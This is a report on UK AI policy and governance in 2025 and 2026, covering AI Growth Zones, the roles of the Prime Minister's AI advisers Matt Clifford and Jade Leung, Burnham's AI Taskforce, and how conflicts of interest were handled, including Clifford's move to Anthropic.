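AI data centres use a great deal of electricity, and some need large amounts of water for cooling. Clifford covered the environmental and security risks in a single recommendation. In response, the government set up an AI Energy Council, where ministers meet energy and technology companies, and said it was placing zones near low-carbon power. Its main example was a group of small nuclear reactors in North Wales, which Narayan later described to MPs as an "aspiration".

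Spotlight on Corruption found that the government's Sustainability Working Group had no environmental organisations as members and met only once between January 2025 and July 2026. In the two years to June 2026, 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both times after deciding to put a zone in the group's area. The government had held no national consultation and had published no national assessment of the zones' environmental and social effects. Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new zones and data centres until there are strict rules for them.

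Narayan told MPs that the zones came from local bids by mayors, councils and universities, in some cases with local companies. This counters the charge that London imposed the zones, but not the complaint that residents had no say, since a council can bid for a data centre without asking the people who will live beside it.

At the same hearing Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked who benefits, and quoted Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, who had argued that American companies were gaining from the zones and from cheap electricity. Narayan replied that Britain needed data centres before it could build AI companies of its own. He said that about three-quarters of a data centre's value goes to the makers of its chips, who are abroad for now. He wanted British data centres to have British-designed chips in three to five years.

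He also told MPs that almost none of the money was public. That is true of the construction costs, but it leaves out the help Kidron was complaining about. The government offers electricity discounts in Scotland and the North East, and gives each zone £5 million to encourage local use of AI.

Policy has since moved some way towards the critics' position. Experts who spoke to SC Media UK for *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* saw a new £1.1 billion programme as a turn towards practical questions of national control. In October 2026, Narayan announced money for chip design in Edinburgh and said Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

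## What did the Prime Minister's AI adviser do from January 2025?

Matt Clifford held the post from January 2025 until the end of July, and his job was to help ministers carry out the Action Plan. Jade Leung took over in August with a wider brief that included preparing Britain for much more powerful AI, and stayed until the end of September 2026. By then Andy Burnham had created an AI Taskforce with its own staff and brought the AISI into the Prime Minister's department. The adviser's post still appeared to be vacant in early December.

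### Clifford's half-year in the post

The government created the post on 13 January 2025, the day it published the plan. Ministers asked Clifford to bring together a team from No. 10 and DSIT, and to work closely with DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit. As a direct appointee, he could not manage these officials or control any money. But he reported to both Starmer and the technology secretary, so he could raise a problem with either when a department was slow to act.

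*Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* sets out four tasks for Clifford. He was to advise on policies to help AI companies grow and other businesses use AI, on ways to attract talented people and entrepreneurs to Britain, and on strengthening the country's "sovereign" AI. He was also to act as an ambassador for AI inside and outside government, including to the leading AI companies. Ministers added that his work as an ambassador should fit in with that of the Office for Investment, the government unit that tries to attract large investors.

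Clifford's background as an investor suited this brief, because he had spent almost 14 years at Entrepreneur First and knew the kind of founders that ministers wanted to attract. It also meant he would be speaking for the government to an industry in which he held shares.

Clifford attended the Paris summit in February. The most important decision for the plan in those months was the Spending Review of June 2025, because ministers had put off most of the funding until then. The review set aside £2 billion for AI. Research Live's *Government's AI adviser to depart for personal reasons* reports that Clifford pointed to this money when he announced his departure. It does not say whether he had helped to secure it. An adviser with access to the Prime Minister was well placed to argue for the money, but the Treasury had to approve it.

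He announced his departure on LinkedIn about five weeks before he left, saying he wanted to spend more time with a sick family member. He remained chair of Entrepreneur First and of the research funder ARIA. He had served just over half of his one-year term as adviser. Research Live described him as leaving after a year in post, which is correct only if his work on the plan in 2024 is included.

Clifford wrote that he was "extremely ambitious" about what his teams could still do in his remaining five weeks. At the official estimate of one day a week, that left about five working days, and he would have worked fewer than 30 days in total as adviser. He may well have worked more, but the estimate suggests that ministers wanted his judgement and contacts, and expected officials to do the daily work of delivering 50 recommendations.

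### Leung and "transformative AI"

Starmer's government announced Leung's appointment on 15 August 2025, two weeks after Clifford left. Clifford called it "a superb appointment (and a major upgrade on the last AI adviser…)", according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). Leung kept her job as the AISI's chief technology officer while she advised the Prime Minister.

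In *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, ministers said Leung would help Britain unlock the benefits of "transformative AI" and prepare for its impacts. They did not define the term, which researchers generally use for AI that would change society as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Clifford's four tasks had all been about getting more AI companies, talent and use, and none covered what the government should do if the technology disrupted the economy or threatened public safety.

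Economic growth remained part of the job, and ministers linked both appointments to the Plan for Change, Starmer's list of targets for the government. Leung's brief was broader than Clifford's but much vaguer. It was a single sentence, with no list of tasks and no deadline, so her work is harder to judge than Clifford's, which can be compared with the recommendations he had written.

### An official in place of an investor

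The biggest practical difference between Leung and Clifford was probably what they knew. Leung ran technical work at the AISI, which tested models before the public could use them. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had used it to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, 2026). No other body outside the United States had early access to Mythos, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Leung could tell the Prime Minister what her own colleagues were finding. Clifford sat on the institute's advisory board but did not work there, and his strength was his knowledge of companies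 and investors.

Clifford's business ties needed careful handling while he was in Downing Street, and they still caused trouble after he left. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told the AI minister in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that Clifford's plan to chair ARIA while working for Anthropic involved a "clear conflict of interest".

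A serving official also has loyalties. While Leung was adviser, ministers had to decide how much to spend on the AISI and whether to give it a basis in law. As one of its leaders, she had an obvious reason to want it to have both funding and legal status. This bias is easier to allow for than a private shareholding, because everyone involved knows where the adviser works. Starmer would still have been sensible to ask someone else whether the institute was good value.

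Leung's position also survived political change better than a special adviser's would have. She stayed when Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary and when Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Burnham then broke up DSIT, so one of the two people she reported to no longer had a department.

On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would step back at the end of the month for personal reasons. Because she held both posts, the Prime Minister lost an adviser and the AISI lost its chief technology officer on the same day. The Cabinet Office described both as "full-time roles", although she had split her time between them. It presumably meant that together they filled her week.

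The published description of Leung's job did not include acting as an ambassador to companies. Ministers still used investors, though, and chose one, James Wise, to chair the Sovereign AI unit.

### The work credited to Leung

When Leung stepped back, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up the AISI, "securing a landmark AI deal between the UK and Ukraine" and establishing AI Growth Zones. The Cabinet Office added that she had supported work on national security, economic growth and the public sector. Government statements about departing staff usually praise them and rarely explain what they did. Other documents support some of these claims better than others.

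Her work at the AISI is the easiest to confirm, but she did much of it before she became the Prime Minister's adviser, and all of it was part of her other job.

"Establishing" is too strong a word for Leung's work on Growth Zones. Clifford had proposed the zones seven months before Leung became adviser, and Narayan himself told MPs that they came from local bids. Leung was in Downing Street for part of the time when ministers were choosing the first five, and may have helped to pick sites or settle arguments between departments.

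The agreement with Ukraine fits her time in the post more closely. Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed it in Kyiv on 24 August 2026, five weeks before she left. It made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform that trains AI models on battlefield data. Thousands of ordinary and infrared cameras collect the data, which shows tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. In return, Ukraine can draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies.

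The two governments had already started pilot projects involving three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project used Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that detects intruders, and a British defence site was about to try it. Another was exploratory work on low-power AI chips for drones and robots.

The UK government's *Britain secures access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs* quotes Burnham, Narayan and the Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, but does not mention Leung. That is weak evidence that she was not involved, because press releases seldom name the officials who negotiate an agreement. As minister for AI, Narayan was well placed to know who had done the work, so it is reasonable to believe that Leung had an important part in the deal. Narayan did not say whether she had proposed it, negotiated the terms or persuaded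 other departments to agree.

Leung's credit on national security is the hardest to establish. She was the AISI's chief technology officer when it ran its early tests of Mythos and Fable, which were national security work. The tests show what the institute could do with early access to a model. To judge her as an adviser, we would need to know what she told Starmer or Burnham about the results and what either of them did next, and governments normally keep such advice private.

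### Burnham's AI Taskforce

On 24 July 2026, within days of Burnham taking office, his government launched an AI Taskforce to direct and carry out its AI strategy, use AI to improve public services and raise economic growth. It had no connection with Ian Hogarth's Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, although ministers again named the Vaccine Taskforce as their model.

Patrick Vallance, the new chair, was a more familiar figure in government than Hogarth had been. He was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and then a science minister in DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says he is best known for leading the Vaccine Taskforce, which overstates his role, since Kate Bingham chaired it. He was also newly appointed to chair a project to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge.

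It is unclear who runs the taskforce. Vallance chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister. According to the Cabinet Office, Narayan "will lead" it, and it reports to him and to Cabinet Secretary Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. In August the government also chose Ollie Ilott to lead it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Most likely, Narayan is the responsible minister, Ilott manages the staff, and Vallance advises and deals with people outside government. This could become awkward if Vallance and Narayan disagree, because Vallance can go to the Prime Minister without Narayan.

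The taskforce sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new department that combines No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. Responsibility for the AISI moved there too, so the institute no longer needed to go through a technology secretary to warn Downing Street. On 30 November, the web page where it published the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell still described the institute as part of DSIT.

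Burnham's reorganisation left some AI policy outside the centre of government. The culture department took over the team that builds AI tools for government, and the business department took on emerging technologies and AI adoption in the economy. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) warned that Burnham might have spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to manage it effectively, and questioned how much of it the AI minister would really oversee. Narayan's posts in the Cabinet Office and the business department partly answer that doubt, but he has none in the culture department.

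Reorganising departments also takes time. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. MPs also faced a delay with the AISI. In July the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and work, but it heard nothing definite until September. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained to Henry de Zoete, the AISI's director, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Byrne did not blame the reorganisation, but the delay began in the same month.

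### Can a unit with staff replace the adviser?

Unlike a lone adviser, a taskforce has officials who can follow a project for months, check what a hospital or council has done with an AI tool, and go back to a department that has missed a deadline. Clifford, who worked one day a week, depended on other people's staff for all of this. A taskforce also keeps working when one person falls ill or resigns. Vallance reports to the Prime Minister, so Burnham has a senior scientist to call even without an adviser in No. 10.

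But a prime minister also needs someone to tell him when the unit is wrong. The taskforce is responsible for the government's AI strategy, so its leaders have a reason to say it is working. The AISI studies dangers and will tend to stress them. AI companies want customers and light regulation. An adviser who runs none of these organisations can help a prime minister decide how much weight to give each one. Leung was only partly independent, because she also worked for the AISI.

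Burnham seems to have accepted that he needed both the taskforce and an adviser. When Leung stepped back, two months after the taskforce began, the Cabinet Office said that a new adviser would follow "in due course". She remained available part-time as the taskforce's security adviser, so its staff can consult her on frontier AI, but that is a different job from briefing the Prime Minister in No. 10.

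### The search for a successor

In October 2026 Burnham was looking for an AI adviser for the Policy Unit, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which summarised a report in *The Guardian*. The adviser would prepare for AI's effect on jobs, particularly the junior professional jobs that new graduates usually take. They would also advise Burnham on frontier AI and AI in public services. He was also hiring for several other subjects, including economic growth and the cost of living, to fill gaps that Starmer's departure had left in the unit.

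This was probably the search for Leung's successor, though EconoTimes does not mention her. The planned job differs from both earlier versions of the post, as the table shows.

| | Clifford, 2025 | Leung, 2025 to 2026 | Adviser sought in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Carry out the Action Plan | Unlock the benefits of "transformative AI" and prepare for its impacts | Prepare for AI's effect on jobs; advise on frontier AI and public services |
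| Place in government | Linked No. 10 and DSIT | Split between No. 10 and the AISI | Policy Unit in No. 10 |
| Official time commitment | One day a week | Part of a full-time week | Not reported |
| Other work | Chair of Entrepreneur First and ARIA | Chief technology officer of the AISI | Not reported |

Under Starmer, none of the Policy Unit's special advisers had a technology brief, and placing the new adviser there would also fill that gap. The adviser would see papers from every department and could point out, for example, that a plan for training accountants had left out AI's effects on accountancy. Clifford and Leung had spent much of their time on the AI industry or the models themselves.

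The government does not appear to have filled the post by early December 2026, and in the meantime Burnham took advice on AI from other people. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and asked them how worried they were about the pace of progress. The next day de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote to him from the AISI. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, they warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this.

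On the Monday, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He announced that Britain would put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda when it took over the presidency in 2027, and that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) credits his conversations with the AISI and the companies' leaders, and does not mention an AI adviser.

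Burnham could clearly get expert advice on frontier AI quickly without an AI adviser. One of the two officials who warned him, de Zoete, had done the adviser's job for Sunak. But the weekend's advice came from the institute that tests the models and two of the companies that build them, and it was about the most extreme risks. It did not cover what would happen to graduates looking for work, the question Burnham had put first in the job description. The new Cabinet committee gives him another reason to fill the post, because he has to chair a meeting where ministers will present their departments' competing plans for AI.

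## How were conflicts of interest handled, and did the safeguards hold?

Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth both owned shares in AI companies when they started working for the government, and DSIT let them continue their business activities under agreed conditions. Hogarth gave up any further profit from the AI companies closest to his taskforce's work. Clifford kept most of his shares, sold his stake in the AI company Faculty and agreed not to make new AI investments while he advised the Prime Minister. These safeguards mostly covered buying and selling shares. They set no limit on the jobs Clifford could take after he left, and in September 2026 he joined Anthropic. The government had agreed that he could also stay on as chair of ARIA, the public research funder, but he resigned within a week of the news.

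### What Clifford owned

People who understand the AI industry well have often founded or invested in AI companies. As government advisers, they could use what they learn to trade shares at a profit. They could also recommend policies that make their own companies more valuable. A department can stop an adviser from trading, but it is much harder to stop a policy that is good for AI companies from enriching an adviser who owns stakes in them.

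In February 2025, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* listed 39 companies in which Clifford owned shares directly, four more that he held through a partnership, and six private funds. Some of the companies, such as the childcare business Koru Kids, had little to do with AI. Others were close to his government work, such as Helsing, which makes AI for armed forces, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing power. Clifford had also co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups and owned parts of many more companies.

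One of the six funds belonged to Plural, Hogarth's investment firm, and Clifford owned shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chaired. Neither investment was improper, but they show how closely connected British technology investors are.

The public cannot tell how much any of these shares were worth. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology withheld the values as personal data when it answered a freedom of information request in October 2024.

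### The conditions on Clifford's adviser post

The terms Clifford accepted for the adviser post in January 2025 applied to a group of companies that DSIT called "the Scope". It covered any company with a significant business in AI applications, model training, AI safety tools, digital skills in Britain, or computing and digital infrastructure. While he was adviser, Clifford agreed to:

- make no new investments in these companies;
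- take no part in decisions to buy or sell investments in them;
- keep his existing shareholdings the same size unless the Permanent Secretary agreed in writing to a change;
- stay out of all public sector purchasing decisions;
- get the Permanent Secretary's agreement before taking any other job.

A separate clause required Clifford to make reasonable efforts to sell his shares in Faculty as soon as he could. He could sell them for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement, so he would not profit if his government work later made the company more valuable. If he still held shares after six months, he and DSIT had to discuss what to do next. He had sold them all by 24 February 2025, about six weeks after his appointment.

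Clifford apparently sold his Faculty shares only after ministers published the Action Plan, in which he urged public services to buy and use more AI. The price cap also depended on when he signed. If he signed in January 2025, the cap alone would not have removed any gain from the previous six months, when he was writing the plan.

Another condition required Clifford to leave any discussion of a matter in which he had a financial interest. This rule is much harder to apply to a national plan for the AI industry than to a contract with a company he part-owned, because almost every recommendation in the plan could affect the value of his investments. More public money for computing, for example, might help dozens of start-ups. If DSIT had applied the rule strictly, Clifford could hardly have done his job, so officials must have understood "matter" to mean something narrower, such as a decision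 about a particular company.

Under the Cabinet Office's 2024 note, which was in force when ministers appointed Clifford, an appointment should go ahead only if a senior official was satisfied that the person had no actual conflict of interest and that the department had dealt with any that people might reasonably perceive. DSIT evidently thought Clifford met this standard. The register lists the conditions he accepted but not the occasions when he left a meeting because of them, so outsiders cannot check how the conditions worked in practice.

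### One investment at four different times

A hypothetical British start-up that makes AI software for hospitals illustrates what the conditions allowed. It asks both Clifford and Entrepreneur First for money. The company is within the Scope because it develops AI applications.

| When the start-up asks | Can Clifford invest his own money? | Can Entrepreneur First invest? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, before he becomes adviser | Yes, but he must declare the shares when he takes the post | Yes, and he can take part in the decision |
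| March 2025, while he is adviser | No | Yes, if he takes no part and has not advised or coached the start-up since his appointment |
| August 2025, just after he leaves | Apparently yes | Only on the same conditions as in March |
| November 2025, more than ten weeks after he leaves | Yes | Yes, and he can take part in the decision |

If Clifford had bought shares in a start-up in December, he could have kept them while he was adviser. He would have needed the Permanent Secretary's permission to sell them, and the Permanent Secretary could have stopped him from keeping any gain made since the day before his term began. If DSIT had considered buying the start-up's software, he would have had to stay out of the decision.

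The August result is odd because the ban on new personal investments lasted only for "the period of your appointment", while the ten-week limit after Clifford left was mainly about Entrepreneur First. During those weeks he could not advise the firm on investments or advise the AI companies it had invested in. The clause also required him to stay out of "all investment decisions", which a strict reader might apply to his own money as well. The Permanent Secretary could lift the limit early if Clifford had no commercially valuable confidential information about government policy for that part of the industry.

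Clifford also had to keep confidential information to himself after he left, and to discuss with the Permanent Secretary whether anything he knew should affect his future investments.

The December case also falls in the four-month gap between Clifford's appointments as reviewer and adviser, when work on the plan was still going on. It is unclear what conditions, if any, applied to his investments then.

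### Hogarth sold more

Hogarth could not keep investments directly related to the taskforce's work, while Clifford could keep shares in AI companies as long as he did not trade them. The stricter rule for Hogarth makes sense because his team was going to test companies' models, including those of Anthropic, in which he had invested.

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three at their June 2023 value, so that he gained nothing from events after he became chair. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal profit from them. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although DSIT did not consider it in scope. Anthropic's value has risen many times over since June 2023, so Hogarth gave up a lot of money to take an unpaid job.

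Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information with his outside business interests. This last promise was probably the hardest for officials to check, because he would still know what he had learned in government meetings when he worked at Plural.

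Henry de Zoete and, most likely, Jade Leung were civil servants, who declare their interests under separate guidance. That guidance, the UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests* (2024), treats even the appearance of a competing interest as a possible conflict. The register where DSIT published Clifford's and Hogarth's declarations is only for direct ministerial appointees, so it would not cover de Zoete or Leung. This leaves the public with much less to check, though it is no reason to suspect a conflict.

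The government can publish conflict-of-interest information about civil servants when it wants to. In August 2026 Sovereign AI, the state's AI investment unit, released *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) for its new managing partner, a civil service appointee.

### How the declarations became public

DSIT at first kept the details of Hogarth's and Clifford's interests private. When it announced Hogarth's appointment in June 2023, it said he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or related safety tools. That September, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee that had just questioned Hogarth, asked for more information. DSIT's Permanent Secretary, Munby (2023), replied that she and Hogarth had gone through his investments in detail and signed a joint statement about them. She declined to publish the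 statement because it was commercially sensitive, but offered to meet Stowell.

The rules on publishing interests were contradictory. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019*, which also applies to direct appointees, requires people to declare relevant interests publicly. But under the government's 2022 policy, *Direct appointments*, these appointees declared their interests to the department "in confidence". DSIT could cite the policy to keep a declaration private, even though the code supported critics who wanted it published.

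On 12 September 2024, nine days after Clifford's official term as reviewer ended, someone made a Freedom of Information request to DSIT for his declarations. The request also covered Saul Klein, another Faculty shareholder with a government role. DSIT published Clifford's declaration on 10 October, citing "the wider public interest". In its reply to the requester the same day, it withheld the copy, saying the information was now available online.

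The requester had also asked how many possible conflicts officials had identified for the Action Plan. DSIT replied that it held no total and pointed to the conditions in Clifford's appointment letter, which it released with some details removed. This was partly reasonable, since the number of conflicts matters less than what officials did about them. But without a list, nobody outside DSIT could check whether the conditions dealt with every conflict.

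Hogarth's declaration followed on 18 October, according to DSIT (2024). He had been chair for 16 months, and Munby had refused to release his agreement almost exactly a year earlier. The timing strongly suggests that the request led to the publication of Clifford's declaration, and it may have led to Hogarth's too.

Clifford's shareholdings were published late, but still before the Action Plan came out in January 2025, so journalists could compare them with his recommendations as soon as they read the plan.

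### What the public list left out

In January 2025, Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Clifford had been on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital while writing the plan. The role was not on his public register. Hakluyt Capital was a £40 million fund that invested in AI, and its founder, Varun Chandra, was Starmer's business adviser. Clifford had joined the board in June 2024, a month before Peter Kyle commissioned the plan.

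DSIT told the newsletter that Clifford had left the fund. Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down only that week, after the newsletter began asking questions. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had not attended any board meetings or advised on any AI company.

He seems to have disclosed the role to the government. Democracy for Sale understood that he had told DSIT about it and that officials had left it off the public list. DSIT did not explain why, but said he had declared all his relevant interests to the department. The failure was therefore probably in publication, which still mattered because readers may assume an incomplete list is complete.

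Entrepreneur First's investments were a bigger gap in the register. They included a stake of about 12% in Accurx, held for Clifford and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million in four years from selling messaging and booking software to the NHS. The register named Clifford as an unpaid director of Accurx but did not mention the stake. DSIT apparently considered the details of Entrepreneur First's investments commercially sensitive. Clifford said he had never worked on any health policy that affected Accurx.

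Democracy for Sale's follow-up, *Revealed*, reported that he had financial interests in almost 500 technology companies, more than ten times as many as he had declared publicly. The problem may have been smaller than that number suggests, since a small indirect stake in a start-up gives an adviser little reason to change a national policy. But readers could not tell which stakes were small, because DSIT had not published their size or the companies' names.

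Public bodies also published different information about the same person's interests. ARIA's board members disclosed personal shareholdings only in private, so its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) listed the directorships and government posts of ARIA's chair, Clifford, but none of his shares, which included holdings in dozens of start-ups.

### The Anthropic job

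Clifford had chaired ARIA since 2022. When he became the Prime Minister's adviser, DSIT wrote in his terms that it did not expect the two roles to conflict, since both were for the government. Working for Anthropic while chairing ARIA was different, because ARIA spends public money on research, including AI research, and Anthropic is a private AI company.

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, according to a letter to MPs from the science minister, McDonald (2026). The code for board members required Clifford to tell ARIA or its parent department about a new job in advance and let them comment. Officials then assessed whether he could do both jobs. In August the interim Permanent Secretary of the business department, which had taken over responsibility for ARIA, agreed to safeguards. Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and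 could not use information from ARIA to help the company.

Clifford's appointment at Anthropic became public on 2 September. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he was to be managing director for international affairs, responsible for the company's work with governments outside North America. That includes the British government. Anthropic said the safeguards would prevent a conflict, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, made decisions about purchases and spending on individual programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

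This defence was reasonable on spending, because a chair who does not choose which projects get money has limited power to favour an employer. It was weaker on access to information. The campaigner Tom Darling argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that ARIA's chair could see confidential details about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026. If Clifford had left the room only when ARIA discussed Anthropic, he would still have heard about Anthropic's competitors and possible purchases. The August safeguards prohibited him from using such information for Anthropic, but nobody could easily check whether he complied.

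Chi Onwurah wrote to the AI minister on 4 September as chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She asked what assessment officials had made and how they would protect commercially valuable information. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal, where the person stays out of the affected decisions.

Clifford resigned two days later and announced it on 7 September. He said he did not want the Anthropic job to distract from ARIA's work. *The Guardian* reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the same facts also fit Clifford's account. Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. But until MPs objected, he had planned to keep both jobs, so the criticism very probably influenced him.

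Onwurah called Matt Clifford's resignation as Aria chair the "right" decision but said that "important questions remain" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

### Two more months at ARIA

The business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked Clifford to stay on as chair of ARIA until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Clifford would therefore chair ARIA and work for Anthropic at the same time for two months, the arrangement MPs had objected to.

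The government set safeguards for this period. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic. Clifford had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and he could not use his position to help its fundraising or public profile. He also had to consider whether Anthropic's public statements might conflict with his duties as chair. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it had applied the safeguards.

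These reports were an improvement on Clifford's terms as the Prime Minister's adviser, which did not mention regular reports on when he had stepped aside. The rule on the wider AI sector also accounted for decisions that could help Anthropic without naming it. But the government still relied on Clifford to keep what he learned in one job out of the other.

McDonald told Onwurah that he was confident in the safeguards and had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process. He did not answer her question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve.

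Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked the government to publish its assessment and the advice behind it. In his committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he also asked whether ministers would review the rules on moving between senior policy roles and large technology companies. He complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation directly. McDonald's letter to Onwurah described the safeguards but did not include the assessment.

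### Did the rules on later jobs apply to Clifford?

Clifford's conditions as adviser could not have stopped him joining Anthropic. Hersey (2025), in *UK prime minister’s national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*, reports that he left that post at the end of July 2025, so the ten-week limit ended around 9 October. Anthropic's announcement came almost 11 months later. The limit also covered only investments and advice to start-ups, and did not mention lobbying. He needed permission for other jobs only while he was adviser.

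The government has stricter rules for ministers and officials. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) cover civil servants, including special advisers, for one or two years after they leave, depending on their grade. The most senior must get official advice before they accept or announce a new job. They cannot lobby the government for their new employer, and lobbying includes asking for meetings or promoting the employer's views outside a formal consultation. The Cabinet Office also expects former officials to avoid in-house lobbying jobs.

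These rules did not automatically apply to Clifford, because a direct ministerial appointee is an office holder, not a civil servant. His being unpaid made no difference, since a paid direct appointee would also have been outside the rules, and former civil servants can need advice even for unpaid jobs.

DSIT could have applied the same rules to its appointees anyway. Under the code for board members, each public body should have its own rules on the jobs members take after they leave. In her 2023 letter to Stowell, Munby wrote that taskforce appointees would be subject to the "standard business appointment rules" when their terms ended. Clifford was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board at the time, so Munby's assurance may have covered him as well as Hogarth.

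There is no sign that the government followed through on the assurance to Parliament in Clifford's case. The published terms he later signed as adviser do not mention the Business Appointment Rules, so they were weaker than the assurance. When McDonald explained how officials had assessed the Anthropic job, he referred only to the code for board members.

Sunak and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, did have to ask for advice before joining Anthropic. They applied to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which the government has since abolished. The committee's *Advice letter* on Sunak limited what he could do in the job. In its *Advice letter* on Booth-Smith, the committee considered his presence at Sunak's May 2023 meeting with the heads of AI companies, and noted that the government had signed an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, months after Booth-Smith left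 No. 10.

Clifford was the Prime Minister's adviser when Kyle signed that agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). The agreement was voluntary and not legally binding, and it is unclear whether Clifford worked on it. But his official tasks included acting as an ambassador to the leading AI companies, so a committee that thought the agreement relevant to Booth-Smith would surely have asked Clifford about it.

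When Potter, a former civil servant less prominent than Clifford, wanted to join the advisory board of the AI trade body UKAI, the Civil Service Commission made sure that both he and UKAI understood he was under a lobbying ban. Stuart, the commission's head, wrote in *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* that Potter would also need advice if he changed his role there. Clifford's published terms contain no similar ban, although he took a job dealing with governments for one of the world's leading AI companies.

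### Would stricter rules drive experts away?

Some critics think no conditions can make these conflicts acceptable. Darling called it "completely untenable" for an Anthropic executive to chair ARIA. He wants a legal waiting period before people who make policy can join the companies it affects. Selling shares does not address his main concern, which is that British start-ups now have to compete with a company whose representative knows the senior politicians and officials they need to persuade, and who met many of them while he was supposed to be helping those start-ups.

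Other critics would accept outsiders with business interests if the government managed and published those interests properly. Sue Hawley of Spotlight on Corruption told Democracy for Sale that "much more robust" management was critical to public confidence. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called DSIT's decision not to publish all of Clifford's interests a "failure of government".

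One argument against strict bans is that government needs people who will return to business. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* (2025) argues that it is in the public interest for former ministers to be able to start a new career or resume an old one. The argument is stronger for unpaid outsiders, who usually never left their careers. Officially, Clifford worked one day a week for about six and a half months. Few investors or AI executives would accept that job if it barred them from their own industry for the next two years.

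The three AI ambassadors DSIT named in November 2025 work even less, at two days a year each, according to Parallel Parliament. A two-year ban on working in AI would make little sense for them.

This argument is more convincing against long bans on employment than against making advisers sell shares or publish their interests. Hogarth sold his stakes in AI companies and still took the job. More than 60 people applied for the post that Suzanne Ashman won at the Sovereign AI unit, though it was a civil service job and may have suited people who could not have worked unpaid. The shortage of experts is real for some roles, but ministers cannot know how serious it is for a particular post unless they let people apply.

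A ban on lobbying would also restrict an adviser much less than a ban on working in the industry. If Clifford had agreed not to lobby the British government for two years, he could still have joined Anthropic and dealt with France, India or Japan. The Cabinet Office's model terms for direct appointees, which it updated in June 2026, require them to keep government information confidential after they leave, but still do not restrict whom they can work for or whether they can lobby former colleagues.

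## How much did the advisers change government policy?

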